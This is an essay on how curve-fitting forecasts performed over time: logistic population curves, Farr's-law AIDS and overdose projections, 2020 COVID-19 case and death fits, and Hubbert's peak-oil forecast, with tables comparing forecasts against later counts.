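In his 1925 presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, the British statistician Udny Yule welcomed Pearl and Reed's work as being of the highest importance for population theory. But he noted that growth on a logistic curve must slow down in the same way as it sped up, and that only experience could show how often real populations follow this pattern. He also suggested that a population might pass from one logistic cycle to another, for example when a farming country begins to industrialize.

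Oliver Baker, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, thought the Pearl–Reed ceiling was too high. The birth rate had fallen from 24.3 per thousand people in 1921 to about 18.8 in 1929, and schools already had fewer children in the lowest grades. He expected the population to peak below 160 million around 1960 and then perhaps decline, unless the immigration laws changed. He used newer and more detailed evidence than the thirteen censuses behind the Pearl–Reed curve, but his forecast was less accurate. In 1960 the population was 179 million and still growing fast.

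Pearl answered such criticism by saying that a population could be expected to stay on its curve only if there had been "no serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of growth. He added that if conditions did change, he and Reed would calculate a new curve, which they did in 1940. They had also proposed that a population could move to a new logistic cycle with a higher ceiling before it reached the old ceiling.

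The condition was reasonable, and Pearl and Reed had attached a version of it to the forecast from the beginning. But their list of relevant conditions covered climate, geology, biology, the economy and society, so they could have attributed almost any failure to a change in one of them. They also could not tell from the census when a change had begun. When they wrote their 1940 article, which appeared five days after Pearl died on November 17, they did not know whether the shortfall of nearly five million people was a passing fluctuation or a new trend. They declined to say which of their two curves would better predict the 1950 census, and hoped to settle the matter that year.

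Raeside (1987) writes in *Modelling and Forecasting Human Populations using Sigmoid Models* that S-curves had "fallen out of favour" by 1940, criticized for poor results and a lack of theoretical validity.

### Projecting births, deaths and migration

The cohort-component method, which replaced them, divides a population by age and sex. The forecaster assumes future birth rates, death rates and migration, applies them to each group, and adds up the results. One advantage is that most of the people who will be thirty in twenty years are already alive. Another is that the method produces forecasts by age, which schools and pension funds need and a curve of total population cannot supply. Baker, who reasoned similarly, believed that population could be predicted "with a greater degree of assurance than any other economic or social fact" if immigration laws stayed the same.

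In its first decades, the method did no better than the logistic curve. Pascal Whelpton made the first American projections with it in 1927. They were 0.5 percent too high in 1930, 4.6 percent too high in 1940, within 0.5 percent in 1950, and 4.3 percent too low by 1955. Pearl and Reed's curve had also run above the census in 1940 and below it in the 1950s. Neither forecast allowed for the Depression or the baby boom, and both came close in 1950, after the effects of those two events had roughly offset each other.

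Forecasts from the 1940s were less accurate, because demographers assumed that birth rates would stay low. Time reported that Whelpton's collaborator Warren Thompson expected the population to reach about 160 million by 1975 and then decline. According to Pflaumer, their joint 1943 projection underestimated annual growth by an average of one percentage point, while logistic curves fitted to the censuses through 1940 underestimated it by about 0.7 points. The U.S. Census Bureau, which began working with Thompson and Whelpton on national projections in the 1940s, published a range of possible populations in 1947. Wyman notes that the actual population exceeded the top of that range within three years. The bureau then raised its projections, but births fell, and by 1975 the population was below the lowest forecast from 1971.

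Over a longer period, the component method did beat the logistic curve. For the Census Bureau's projections made between 1947 and 1994, Pflaumer reports a typical error in the annual growth rate of 0.37 percentage points over ten years and 0.43 over twenty, which makes the projected population about 9 percent too high or too low after twenty years. Logistic forecasts starting between 1950 and 2000, a period that does not match exactly, had errors of 0.70 and 0.60 points. But the bureau's method had little advantage over assuming that the latest growth rate would continue, which gave errors of 0.30 and 0.46 points.

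## Farr's law and the AIDS forecast of 1990

According to Farr's law, an epidemic rises and falls along a roughly symmetrical bell curve. A forecaster who accepts this can calculate an epidemic's decline from its rise, before the decline begins. In March 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California did so for AIDS in the United States, using annual counts of new cases from 1982 to 1987. They concluded in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that new cases had peaked in late 1988 and that the epidemic would total about 200,000 cases. By the end of 2000, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had received reports of 774,467 cases.

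### The arithmetic of the bell curve

William Farr, a founder of modern epidemiology, derived the law in 1840 from deaths in a smallpox outbreak in England. In 1866 he used similar arithmetic to forecast the end of a cattle plague. According to *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, John Brownlee later followed him in fitting a normal curve, or bell curve, to case counts.

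The calculation uses two ratios. The first is one year's count divided by the previous year's count. The second is one year's first ratio divided by the previous year's first ratio. *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law*, which applies the method to the coronavirus, likens the first ratio to the speed of an epidemic and the second to its acceleration.

Suppose a disease causes 100, 400 and 800 cases in three successive years. The first ratios are 4 and 2, so the second ratio is 1/2. Bregman and Langmuir's method assumes that the second ratio stays constant. The next first ratios are therefore 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which give 800, 400 and 100 cases. The resulting series of 100, 400, 800, 800, 400 and 100 is symmetrical, and the first three counts determine it.

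A constant second ratio below 1 produces a normal curve, because the logarithm of the count follows a parabola that opens downward. Exponential growth has a constant first ratio, so its second ratio is 1 and it never peaks. The date of the peak therefore depends heavily on how far the second ratio is below 1. The forecaster has to estimate the second ratio from how growth slows during the rise, and assume that growth will keep slowing at the same rate until the epidemic ends.

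### The forecast and the counts

In Bregman and Langmuir's data, new cases rose from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) gives their forecasts for four later years, and a constant second ratio of about 0.865 reproduces all of them. The table compares these forecasts with the number of cases that health departments reported each year and the number by year of diagnosis. The reported cases come from CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* for 1988 and 1989 and from *Selected Notifiable Diseases* for 1990 and 1995. The counts by year of diagnosis, in the last column, come from a later CDC table.

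| Year | First ratio | Forecast | Reported that year | Diagnosed that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1.14 | 21,978 | 32,196 | 36,099 |
| 1989 | 0.98 | 21,604 | 35,238 | 43,474 |
| 1990 | 0.85 | 18,363 | 41,595 | 49,511 |
| 1995 | 0.41 | 921 | 71,547 | 69,774 |

The forecast was already far too low when it appeared. For 1988 and 1989 together, the curve gave 43,582 cases, but health departments had reported 67,434. The total of 200,000 did not last much longer. By the end of October 1995, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported, the count had reached 501,310. (The curve's own yearly values add up to only about 145,000, so the published total must have included something more, perhaps an allowance for unreported cases.)

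Bregman and Langmuir had expected a small number of cases to continue each year after the epidemic. New cases did eventually fall, but from 2000 to 2005 health departments still reported about 41,000 to 44,000 a year, nearly twice the forecast peak.

The journal printed two critical editorials beside the article, by researchers at CDC and the National Cancer Institute. Its editor, George Lundberg, told reporters that three peer reviewers had urged him to publish and that the method might be right. Bregman argued that attention to rising case numbers distracted from the problem that would persist afterwards. Two months earlier, Langmuir (1990), in *Letter from Alexander D. Langmuir to David E. Rogers*, had complained about "inflammatory" predictions of 100,000 more cases within eighteen months, and feared for the credibility of public health leaders. He had reason to think that figure too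 high, since the 1990 pace would bring only about 62,000 reports in eighteen months.

### Changing definitions and late reports

Some of the gap between forecast and count comes from a change in the definition of AIDS rather than from the epidemic. In September 1987, near the end of the six years that Bregman and Langmuir used, CDC broadened the definition to include illnesses such as HIV wasting syndrome and began to accept some diagnoses without laboratory confirmation of the illness.

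CDC estimated in *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States* that about 15 percent of recent cases did not fit the earlier list of illnesses. Without them, the reports for 1989 would still have come to about 30,000, or 39 percent more than the forecast. But that total includes unconfirmed diagnoses of the older illnesses, so the 15 percent estimate understates the effect of the change in definition. In *Los Alamos Science*, Colgate, Stanley and colleagues (1989) put about 14 percent of the 74,904 cases reported by the third quarter of 1988, or about 10,500, in the new categories. If nearly all of these reached CDC in 1988, the new definition could account for the whole error in that year's forecast.

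The 1987 change in definition cannot explain why reports and the curve diverged from 1988 to 1990, because the same definition applied throughout. Over those years reports rose by 29 percent, while the curve fell by 16 percent.

Counting by date of diagnosis makes the growth look faster. Reports rose by 9 percent from 1988 to 1989, but diagnoses rose by 14 percent between the twelve-month periods ending in September of those years. One reason for the difference is that some health departments sent in 2,289 older cases in 1988 that had newly become reportable, compared with 623 in 1989. Without these cases, reports rose by 16 percent.

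The later figures are harder to compare because the definition of AIDS changed. According to CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition*, from January 1993 it also covered people with HIV whose count of CD4 immune cells had fallen below 200 per microliter. CDC's *U.S. HIV and AIDS cases reported through December 1993* lists 106,949 cases for that year. CDC's table of diagnoses also counts some people under definitions that took effect after they fell ill. Even so, the change in definition could explain the error for 1995 only if it had multiplied the number of cases nearly eightyfold.

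Reporting delays probably contributed to the error too. *Report of the Workgroup on Epidemiology and Surveillance*, published by the U.S. Public Health Service in 1988, estimated that diagnoses in 1987 would reach 25,200 once all reports had arrived, well above the 19,333 that Bregman and Langmuir used. An undercount at the end of the data makes the forecast peak earlier, just as it lowers the estimated ceiling of a logistic curve.

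Repeating the calculation with CDC's later, fuller counts for 1982 to 1987 gives an average second ratio of 0.872, hardly different from before, but the curve starts from a higher level and a faster growth rate. It gives about 43,000 cases for both 1989 and 1990, which is almost exactly right for 1989 and 13 percent too low for 1990. For 1995 it gives about 5,400, against almost 70,000 diagnoses. The fuller counts, which nobody had in 1990, would have improved the forecast for a couple of years, but it would still have wrongly predicted a decline.

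### A different curve through the same years

Colgate and colleagues had found that another formula matched the cumulative number of cases from mid-1982 to early 1987 to within 2 percent:

A = 174.6 × (t − 1981.2)³ + 340

Here A is the total number of cases so far and t is the date in years. This cubic curve has no peak. The next table compares the new cases per year implied by the cubic with those from the bell curve. The bell curve's values before 1987 come from applying its constant second ratio backward in time.

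| Year | New cases, bell curve | New cases, cubic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 2,700 | 2,800 |
| 1984 | 5,500 | 5,700 |
| 1985 | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| 1986 | 14,700 | 14,800 |
| 1987 | 19,300 | 20,800 |
| 1988 | 22,000 | 28,000 |
| 1989 | 21,600 | 36,100 |
| 1990 | 18,400 | 45,300 |
| 1995 | 900 | 107,200 |

The cubic and the bell curve differ by less than 5 percent from 1983 to 1986, but by 1990 the cubic gives about two and a half times as many new cases. The cubic would have been a good forecast for a while, 3 percent above the reports for 1989 and 9 percent above those for 1990. Later it would have been too high, where the bell curve was too low, with about 1.36 million cases by the end of 2000. Colgate and colleagues did not present the cubic as a forecast, and wrote that they needed more data to tell whether cubic growth had continued.

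### Slow illness and separate epidemics

Both curves describe the number of people falling ill, which is a poor measure of how many are becoming infected. CDC's analysts estimated the median time from HIV infection to AIDS at about ten years, and it varies widely from person to person. Most of the people who fell ill in the early and middle 1980s had caught the virus before anyone knew of it. Even if all transmission had stopped in 1987, new AIDS cases would have continued for many years.

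Evidence available before the article appeared gave reason to doubt a total of 200,000 cases. The Public Health Service estimated in 1988 that between 1 million and 1.5 million Americans had HIV, and in some groups followed for nine years after infection, up to half had developed AIDS. If half of one million infected people eventually developed AIDS, the country would have 500,000 cases even with no new infections.

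The growth rate had certainly slowed. Colgate and colleagues calculated that the doubling time had lengthened from less than six months to more than two years. They rejected the popular explanation that people had changed their behavior, because any such change had come too late to affect most of the cases in the data. They proposed instead that the virus spread first among the people with the riskiest sexual behavior and then more slowly through larger, lower-risk groups. If they were right, growth could slow while most of the epidemic's victims were still to come. The evidence for the details was thin and included a 1948 survey of American men's sexual activity and data from London clinics.

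National totals also combined several epidemics at different stages. In 1989 CDC found that cases among people infected by blood transfusions had leveled off or possibly begun to fall, because routine screening of donated blood had started in 1985. Cases among gay and bisexual men were still rising, but more slowly than before. Cases were rising faster among people who injected drugs, their heterosexual partners, and children infected by their mothers. The sum of several bell curves with different peaks generally isn't a bell curve. A single bell curve fitted to the total will mostly reflect the largest group, and gay and bisexual men made up about two-thirds of the early cases.

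### Back-calculation and the official projections

Back-calculation, which Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail introduced in 1986, takes the delay into account. Rothenberg (1993), in *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, gives its central equation:

A(t) = ∫ I(x) H(t − x) dx

A(t) is the number of new AIDS cases at time t, H(t − x) is the number of people who became infected x years earlier, and I(x) is the share of infected people who fall ill after x years. Analysts know A from the reports and estimate I from patients whose date of infection is known. They then calculate the past infections, H, that would have produced the observed cases. To forecast, they use the same equation to calculate when the people already infected will fall ill.

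The method is much less informative about recent infections, because few recently infected people are ill yet. One analyst's calculation implied only about 10,000 new infections among adults and adolescents from 1986 through 1988. Data on military personnel suggested there were far more, so CDC instead used a version that assumed larger numbers. Treatment also complicates the method by lengthening the incubation period. Brookmeyer assumed that from July 1987 some patients received care that cut their risk of progressing by 65 percent.

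Researchers disagreed about how much treatment mattered. *Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S.* (1992), an economics paper from Columbia University, concluded that both back-calculation and extrapolation tended to forecast too many cases. It found no evidence that drugs were responsible and attributed the errors mainly to a large fall in new infections among gay men that began between 1983 and 1985.

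The best-known official forecast, the Public Health Service's 1986 projection of 270,000 cases by the end of 1991, was an extrapolation. Morgan and Curran described the method in *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*. They corrected the monthly reports for delays, then rescaled the counts with a Box–Cox transformation, fitted a parabola and extended it to 1991. The method is closely related to Farr's law, because Box–Cox transformations include the logarithm, and a downward-opening parabola fitted to the logarithms of the counts corresponds to a bell curve. With the transformation Morgan and Curran used, however, the curve kept rising, from 15,800 new cases in 1986 to 74,000 in 1991.

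By 1988 the Public Health Service expected the final counts for 1986 and 1987 to be 8 to 10 percent higher than projected, partly because of the new definition. But the projected total for the end of 1991 was about 17 percent above the 230,941 cases that Rothenberg gives. He also cites an adjusted figure of 272,510, which nearly matches the projection, but Morgan and Curran had projected only cases reported to CDC. Their 68 percent range for 1991 alone was 46,000 to 92,000.

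Two more years of data did not improve the official extrapolation. In 1988 the Public Health Service used the same method to project 365,000 cases by the end of 1992, with a range of 205,000 to 440,000. Rothenberg's provisional count for that date is 284,840, so the central figure was 28 percent too high. Growth had slowed around the middle of 1987, too recently to have much effect on the fitted curve.

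Forecasts for the end of 1991 varied widely whatever the method. Rothenberg lists five extrapolations ranging from 185,000 to 324,000 cases and two back-calculation models ranging from 84,000 to 295,000. Back-calculation had a better biological basis, but these early results don't show that it was more accurate. Bregman and Langmuir's curve implies only about 130,000 cases by that date, fewer than any of the five extrapolations.

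Rothenberg also fitted two simpler curves to the data through 1984. A straight line gave 11,068 cases by the end of 1992, while an exponential curve gave 9,311,202.

### Farr's law and drug overdose deaths

In *Applying Farr's Law to project the drug overdose mortality epidemic* (2014), Darakjy, Brady and colleagues used Bregman and Langmuir's method to forecast overdose deaths in the United States. Annual deaths had risen from 6,094 in 1980 to 41,340 in 2011. Sales of opioid painkillers had leveled off after 2007, which gave them some outside evidence that a peak was near. They calculated that deaths would peak at about 50,000 a year in 2016 and 2017, drop to 41,686 in 2022 and return to roughly the 1980 rate by 2034.

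Deaths did not follow this path. Wickizer, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *The American fentanyl epidemic*, report that unintentional overdoses of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, killed 70,813 people in 2022. In 2012 fentanyl had killed 2,139. The 2022 toll is 70 percent higher than the forecast for all drugs combined, which also included suicides. According to Böttcher, Chou and D’Orsogna (2023), in *Modeling and forecasting age-specific drug overdose mortality in the United States*, fentanyl and methamphetamines have been the main cause of the surge in overdose deaths since 2013. This was a regime change that the death counts through 2011 could hardly have revealed. Darakjy and colleagues had warned that restrictions on prescription drugs might lead people to switch to substances such as heroin, but their curve did not account for this.

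Even without fentanyl, the forecast was sensitive to the choice of years. Darakjy and colleagues set the second ratio at 0.9876, the average for 2007 through 2011. The five values were 0.906, 0.968, 1.003, 1.020 and 1.041. The last three were above 1, so growth had been speeding up again for three years. Leaving out 2007 raises the average to 1.008, and the same calculation then gives no peak and about 161,000 deaths in 2022.

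## Logistic fits to COVID-19 case curves in 2020

In *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, Dávid Tátrai and Zoltán Várallyay, who worked for Furukawa Electric in Budapest, fitted logistic curves to public case counts for most of the world. Using data available on March 27, 2020, they estimated how many cases each country or region would eventually have and when it would reach 95 percent of that total. For Brazil they forecast 5,288 cases, with 95 percent of them by April 6. Brazil passed that total by the end of March and had a million confirmed cases in June.

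### A reliability rule from Chinese provinces

Tátrai and Várallyay looked for a way to recognize unreliable early fits by studying Chinese provinces whose outbreaks had ended. With about ten days of data, the estimated ceiling was usually 10 to 50 times the true total. Over the next 10 to 20 days, the estimate fell toward the true total, and its ratio to the current case count also fell. When this ratio was between 2 and 3, the estimate was at most double the true total, and below 2 the error was moderate. They therefore highlighted every forecast with a ratio above 3 as unreliable.

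The table shows Brazil, whose ratio was 1.55, and four other places that passed the test. Dividing each forecast total by its ratio gives the count on March 27. The later American count comes from *Reconstructing and forecasting the COVID-19 epidemic in the United States* (2020), by Chen, Chen and Chen. Kriston's *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth* (2020) lists Belarus, Quebec and Sweden among regions with at least 10,000 cases, so their later counts are minimums.

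| Place | Cases on March 27 | Ratio | Forecast total | 95 percent by | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3,400 | 1.55 | 5,288 | April 6 | about 12,000 on April 6 |
| Belarus | 93 | 1.21 | 113 | April 6 | at least 10,000 on April 29 |
| Quebec | 2,020 | 1.28 | 2,585 | March 31 | at least 10,000 on April 12 |
| Sweden | 3,060 | 1.90 | 5,818 | April 24 | at least 10,000 on April 12 |
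| United States | 101,600 | 2.68 | 272,177 | April 10 | 492,416 on April 10 |

Under the rule, the final American total would have been between about 136,000 and 272,000 cases. The count reached 277,205 on April 3, a week after the forecast.

In the Chinese data, the estimated ceiling started much too high, so a falling ratio meant that the estimate was becoming more accurate. But an estimate that is too low also gives a low ratio. Although Tátrai and Várallyay required that a series be past its period of huge overestimates, a few days of slower reporting can lower the ratio just as the approach of a real ceiling does.

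Selection bias made the rule look better than it was. A forecast could be compared with the final total only after an outbreak had ended, so the rule was based entirely on outbreaks that had leveled off within weeks under strict controls. Most were small, with totals under 1,500. Hubei, which had the great majority of China's cases, appears in the table without a usable fit. Some of the outbreaks counted as finished had started again. Shanghai's fitted ceiling was 376 cases, but its ratio of 0.8 implies that it already had about 470.

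*Outbreak Trends of Coronavirus Disease–2019 in India* (Tiwari, Kumar and Guleria, 2020) used the pattern of China's outbreak more directly, to forecast that India's would peak in the second half of April and be under control around the end of May. Kriston found that India's cumulative cases were still growing in early June, with little or no sign of slowing.

### Fits to American and world totals

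Waiting for more data improved short-term forecasts but not estimates of the final total. Chen and colleagues fitted a five-parameter logistic curve to new American cases from March 21 to April 4, two weeks when they expected testing to be relatively complete. They predicted 31,582 new cases for April 9, and 31,705 were reported. They also forecast that new cases would peak around April 7 and that the epidemic would total at least 792,548 cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 789,162 to 795,934. The count passed 800,000 on April 21, more than three weeks before the article appeared.

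The interval extended less than half a percent either way because its calculation assumed that the formula was correct. The forecast also shows the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe, with an inflection point close to the forecast date and a ceiling about twice the count at the time. Chen and colleagues suggested that the forecast was too low partly because most cases in their data came from New York and New Jersey, where growth was flattening, while the epidemic was still spreading in states such as Michigan, Florida and Louisiana. The national curve combined epidemics at different stages, as it had with AIDS.

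In July 2020, Wang, Zheng and colleagues published a worldwide forecast in *Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19 with Logistic Model and Machine Learning*. They used data up to June 16, when there were about 8.04 million confirmed cases. They estimated a ceiling on total cases with a logistic fit and entered it into Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook, which drew a curve up to it. Because the ceiling was an input, Prophet could not correct it if it was too low. They predicted that the pandemic would peak in late October, with 14.12 million people infected in total.

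In July 2020, the world passed the 14.12 million cases that Wang and colleagues had forecast. By the time Sandberg and colleagues reviewed the forecast in 2021, the count was at least ten times as high. The mistake is clearest for Brazil, where Wang and colleagues presented a good three-week forecast as the size of the whole epidemic. For countries already past their fastest growth, they took the curve's value 20 days after the latest data as the maximum. This gave Brazil a final total of about 1.7 million cases, which it passed in early July, about three weeks after their data ended.

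### Accuracy across 251 regions

Kriston, a researcher at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, tested logistic forecasts more systematically. He used data up to March 29, 2020, for 251 countries and regions, published his forecasts in early April, and later compared them with the reported counts. Because half the regions had no more than 25 days of data, he used a hierarchical model, which fits all regions together and assumes that their parameters vary around a common average. The forecast for a region with few observations is therefore based partly on data from the others.

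The typical error in the table is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. It is converted here from logarithms to a factor.

| Time ahead | Typical error | More than three times too high | More than three times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | factor of 2.5 | 7% of regions | 12% of regions |
| One month | factor of 4.0 | 19% | 20% |
| Two months | factor of 7.1 | 20% | 29% |

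Kriston found the accuracy surprisingly high for such early data. The median error was always below 20 percent, but mostly because forecasts that were too high balanced those that were too low. After two months, nearly half of the forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of three. He also reports a very strong correlation between forecast and actual counts, but he calculated it on a logarithmic scale for regions that ranged from a handful of cases to more than a million. A model can rank such regions roughly correctly and still be several times too high or too low for many of them.

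The largest errors among badly affected places were underestimates. The forecasts for May 29 were more than 100 times too low for Belarus and more than 400 times too low for Bangladesh, while Austria's was about four times too high. For Quebec, Kriston forecast more than 16,000 cases by April 12, about two-thirds too many. Tátrai and Várallyay, using data only two days older, had forecast a final total of 2,585 cases for the province.

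Curves without a ceiling are not necessarily more reliable. *A simple model for the total number of SARS-CoV-2 infections* (Blanco, Stafford and colleagues, 2021) compared several formulas on the early epidemics of 28 countries. In 15 of them, an exponential curve produced at least one forecast wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. From Portugal's first ten days of data, it projected 34 million cases in a country of 10.3 million people. A Gompertz curve projected 18,953 and a parabola 24,957, compared with 23,683 actual cases on the final day of the test.

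The Gompertz curve matched past data best, but its ceilings were unreliable. The ceiling for India was 0.33 percent of the population, or about 4.5 million people, and the country passed it in September 2020. Blanco and colleagues preferred the parabola, which has no ceiling. Its 95 percent intervals contained the actual count about half the time in forecasts up to ten days ahead. They ended some of their forecast tests on the last day before the parabola stopped fitting well, which made its results look better. Their comparison supports using a parabola for about a week but provides little evidence about longer forecasts.

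### The bell curve in American death forecasts

The best-known curve fit of 2020, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, forecast deaths instead of cases. It was discussed at a White House briefing on March 31. According to Quartz's *What the IHME Covid-19 model can and can't tell the US*, the biologist Carl Bergstrom explained that the model used the Gaussian error function. This function makes daily deaths follow a symmetrical bell curve, the shape Bregman and Langmuir had assumed for AIDS cases.

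In late March IHME forecast 81,114 American deaths over the next four months, with a 95 percent interval from 38,242 to 162,106. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, IHME also forecast that daily deaths would fall below ten between May 31 and June 6. In early April IHME changed the total to 81,766 and narrowed the interval to 49,431 to 136,401. Hundreds of Americans were still dying each day in early June. The death toll passed the central forecast in mid-May and reached about 150,000 by the end of July, which was within the first interval but above the revised one.

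IHME's *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020) assumed that every state would adopt social distancing within a week and maintain it throughout the epidemic. Several states still had no shelter-in-place policy when Chen and colleagues wrote their article, so the assumption did not hold. This could explain part of the error in the four-month total, but it cannot explain poor forecasts for the next day.

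*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked those daily forecasts state by state. From March 30 to April 2, between 51 and 76 percent of states had death counts outside the 95 percent intervals, when about 5 percent should have if the intervals were right. The errors changed direction, with more states below their intervals than above them on March 30 and the reverse on March 31.

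More recent data did not reliably improve the forecasts, even over a few days. For April 1, the actual count fell within the interval forecast three days earlier in 43 percent of states, two days earlier in 37 percent, and one day earlier in only 24 percent. The intervals in IHME's April updates contained the actual count more often. Marchant and colleagues attribute this largely to wider intervals, because the central forecasts were no more accurate. The intervals narrowed again after a major revision in early May, and on May 2 they contained the actual count in only 45 percent of states.

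Irregular reporting probably caused some of these misses. Daily death counts jump when a health department clears a backlog, and public sources gave different counts for the same day. But a prediction interval for reported deaths should allow for irregular reporting, and the first intervals were far too narrow to do so.

### Spain before its peak

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone could tell from a growing epidemic when it would peak. They started from the standard epidemic model, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover or die, and added a lockdown. In their model, susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. As the lockdown takes effect, the average number of people each case infects falls from R₀ toward:

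R₀ × p/(p + q)

If a lockdown brings the reproduction number below 1, infections peak and decline. If the number stays above 1, infections keep growing exponentially, but at a lower rate, until susceptible people start to run out. The curve bends at first in both cases, so a bend does not show that the lockdown has worked.

Spain closed its schools on March 11 and imposed a strict lockdown on March 14. Castro and colleagues fitted their model to daily data up to March 29. The lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak in 26 percent of the parameter combinations, weighted by how well they explained the data, and only slowed the growth in the rest. The exact percentages depend on the model and on the parameter values they considered plausible beforehand, but their forecasts included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth.

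To remove any doubt about data quality, they then generated a series without noise from the model itself, using typical parameter values from the Spanish fit. With these values, the lockdown is too weak to stop the epidemic, and active cases double every 1.7 days at first and eventually about every 31 days. Fitted to the growing phase alone, the model correctly gave only a 3 percent chance that the lockdown would stop the epidemic. Perfect data therefore came close to settling whether there would be a peak, but left a wide range of possibilities for how fast cases would grow after the fitted period.

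A logistic curve cannot represent an epidemic that slows down without stopping. Castro and colleagues point out that it also cannot represent long plateaus like those in Spain and Italy. Spain's active cases peaked around April 18, but even with three more weeks of data, the model could not predict the end of the epidemic to within three months.

### Four possible causes

Only some of the causes of the 2020 failures involved a change in the epidemic. A curve's ceiling is difficult to estimate from an early segment, and this weak identifiability would have caused errors even if nothing had changed. Alberti and Faranda (2020), in *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, fitted logistic curves to different stretches of the Chinese outbreak and compared them with the series through late March. The largest gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 for a curve fitted to the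 first week, 0.50 for the first two weeks and 0.10 for the first 30 days. Only the last was small enough to pass their statistical test. For Lombardy in Italy, even 30 days of data did not give good forecasts for the following days.

Changes in testing distorted the data. In February 2020, Chinese doctors began diagnosing COVID-19 from symptoms because they did not have enough tests, and the daily count jumped. *An Efficient COVID-19 Prediction Model* fits the complete Chinese outbreak well except around that jump, but a forecaster working in mid-February could have mistaken the jump for faster spread. A shortage of tests can also make spread look slower. If laboratories can confirm only a fixed number of cases a day, the cumulative count stops growing exponentially while infections continue to multiply, and a logistic fit may wrongly indicate that the count is nearing its ceiling.

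Lockdowns changed the growth process that the curves described. Tátrai and Várallyay assumed that testing and behavior would stay constant, and mentioned that restrictions or new registration methods might explain a sudden break in South Korea's curve. Kriston's model assumed that control measures were similar everywhere. He attributes his overestimates for Austria and Switzerland to very successful measures, and his underestimates for places such as India and Qatar to measures that may have worked less well.

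Relaxing restrictions could start growth again because most people had not yet had the disease. A curve that leveled off under lockdown showed only how many people the virus had infected under those restrictions, so even a perfect fit to the first wave would have given the wrong ceiling for the pandemic.

New variants probably played little part in these early failures. Alberti and Faranda list changes in the virus among the possible reasons for poor forecasts, but Alpha, one of the first variants known to have driven new waves, came to public attention only in December 2020. By then Brazil, the United States and the world had long passed the totals forecast for them. The world count passed the figure Wang and colleagues gave within weeks, too soon for variants to be the explanation, though they can help explain why it later rose to more than ten times that figure.

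### Forecasts that prompt action

Forecasters sometimes defend a failed warning as self-defeating, meaning that people acted on it and prevented what it predicted. If a government imposes a lockdown because of a forecast of many deaths, fewer people die and the forecast turns out too high.

Spain is an example of why such a claim is hard to prove. The fit to data through March 29 gave a 74 percent chance that the existing lockdown would fail. On March 30 Spain closed all nonessential businesses for two weeks, and the peak followed in April. Castro and colleagues consider the closure justified and think it may have helped. But their fit had given the earlier lockdown about a one-in-four chance of success, so the peak might have come without the closure. The government also could not have been responding to this fit, which used data from the day before the closure.

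The defense fails for most of the forecasts described here because they were too low. A government that believed Brazil would have only 5,288 cases had less reason to act, and inaction would have made the forecast even less accurate. Blanco and colleagues warn that underestimates can weaken the response to an epidemic. IHME's forecast already assumed that every state would practice social distancing, so distancing alone would not have made it wrong.

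A forecast that is too high can also mislead people about which measures work. If the predicted cases never appear, Blanco and colleagues write, a useless or even harmful measure can seem to have prevented them. To show that a warning helped, a forecaster would need to predict what would happen with and without the measure, and show that the warning influenced the decision to adopt it. Kriston's fourfold overestimate for Austria meets neither condition. He made a single forecast based on average control measures, and Austria had already gone into lockdown about two weeks before his data ended.

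## Hubbert's forecasts of peak oil

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in San Antonio that US crude oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He started from a geological estimate of all the oil the country could ever produce and worked out when production would have to start falling. Production peaked in 1970, mostly declined until 2008, and then recovered, passing the 1970 record in 2018.

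### Drawing the curve of 1956

Hubbert built his total from geologists' estimates. L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil had estimated that the country's land area would yield 110 billion barrels with the production practices of about 1948. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because companies had since learned to recover more, then added 20 billion for the seabed off Texas, Louisiana and California, for a total of 150 billion barrels.

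Hubbert then extended the production curve by hand on a grid in which each rectangle represented 25 billion barrels. Total production of 150 billion barrels would fill six rectangles. The 52.5 billion already produced had filled slightly more than two, which left about four. Production was still rising, but it had to peak soon because the long, slow decline of old fields also had to fit into the remaining four. He found it almost impossible to meet these conditions with a curve much different from one that peaked in about 1965.

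For a second curve, Hubbert assumed that his estimate of the total was 50 billion barrels too low, an error equal to eight East Texas oil fields. The extra oil delayed the predicted peak only until about 1970.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar date for the first curve. A symmetrical curve peaks when half the oil has been produced. With a total of 150 billion barrels, the halfway point was 22.5 billion barrels away, and at the 1955 rate of 2.42 billion barrels a year, the country would reach it in early 1965.

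The second curve does not follow this rule. It peaked at about 3 billion barrels a year, and even if production had run at that rate from the start, it would not have reached the halfway point of 100 billion until late 1971. Hubbert therefore drew the peak slightly before the midpoint. Richard Duncan, an engineer who admired the forecast, also argued in Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)* that the curve was not symmetrical and that Hubbert had combined a drawing technique with everything he knew about the industry.

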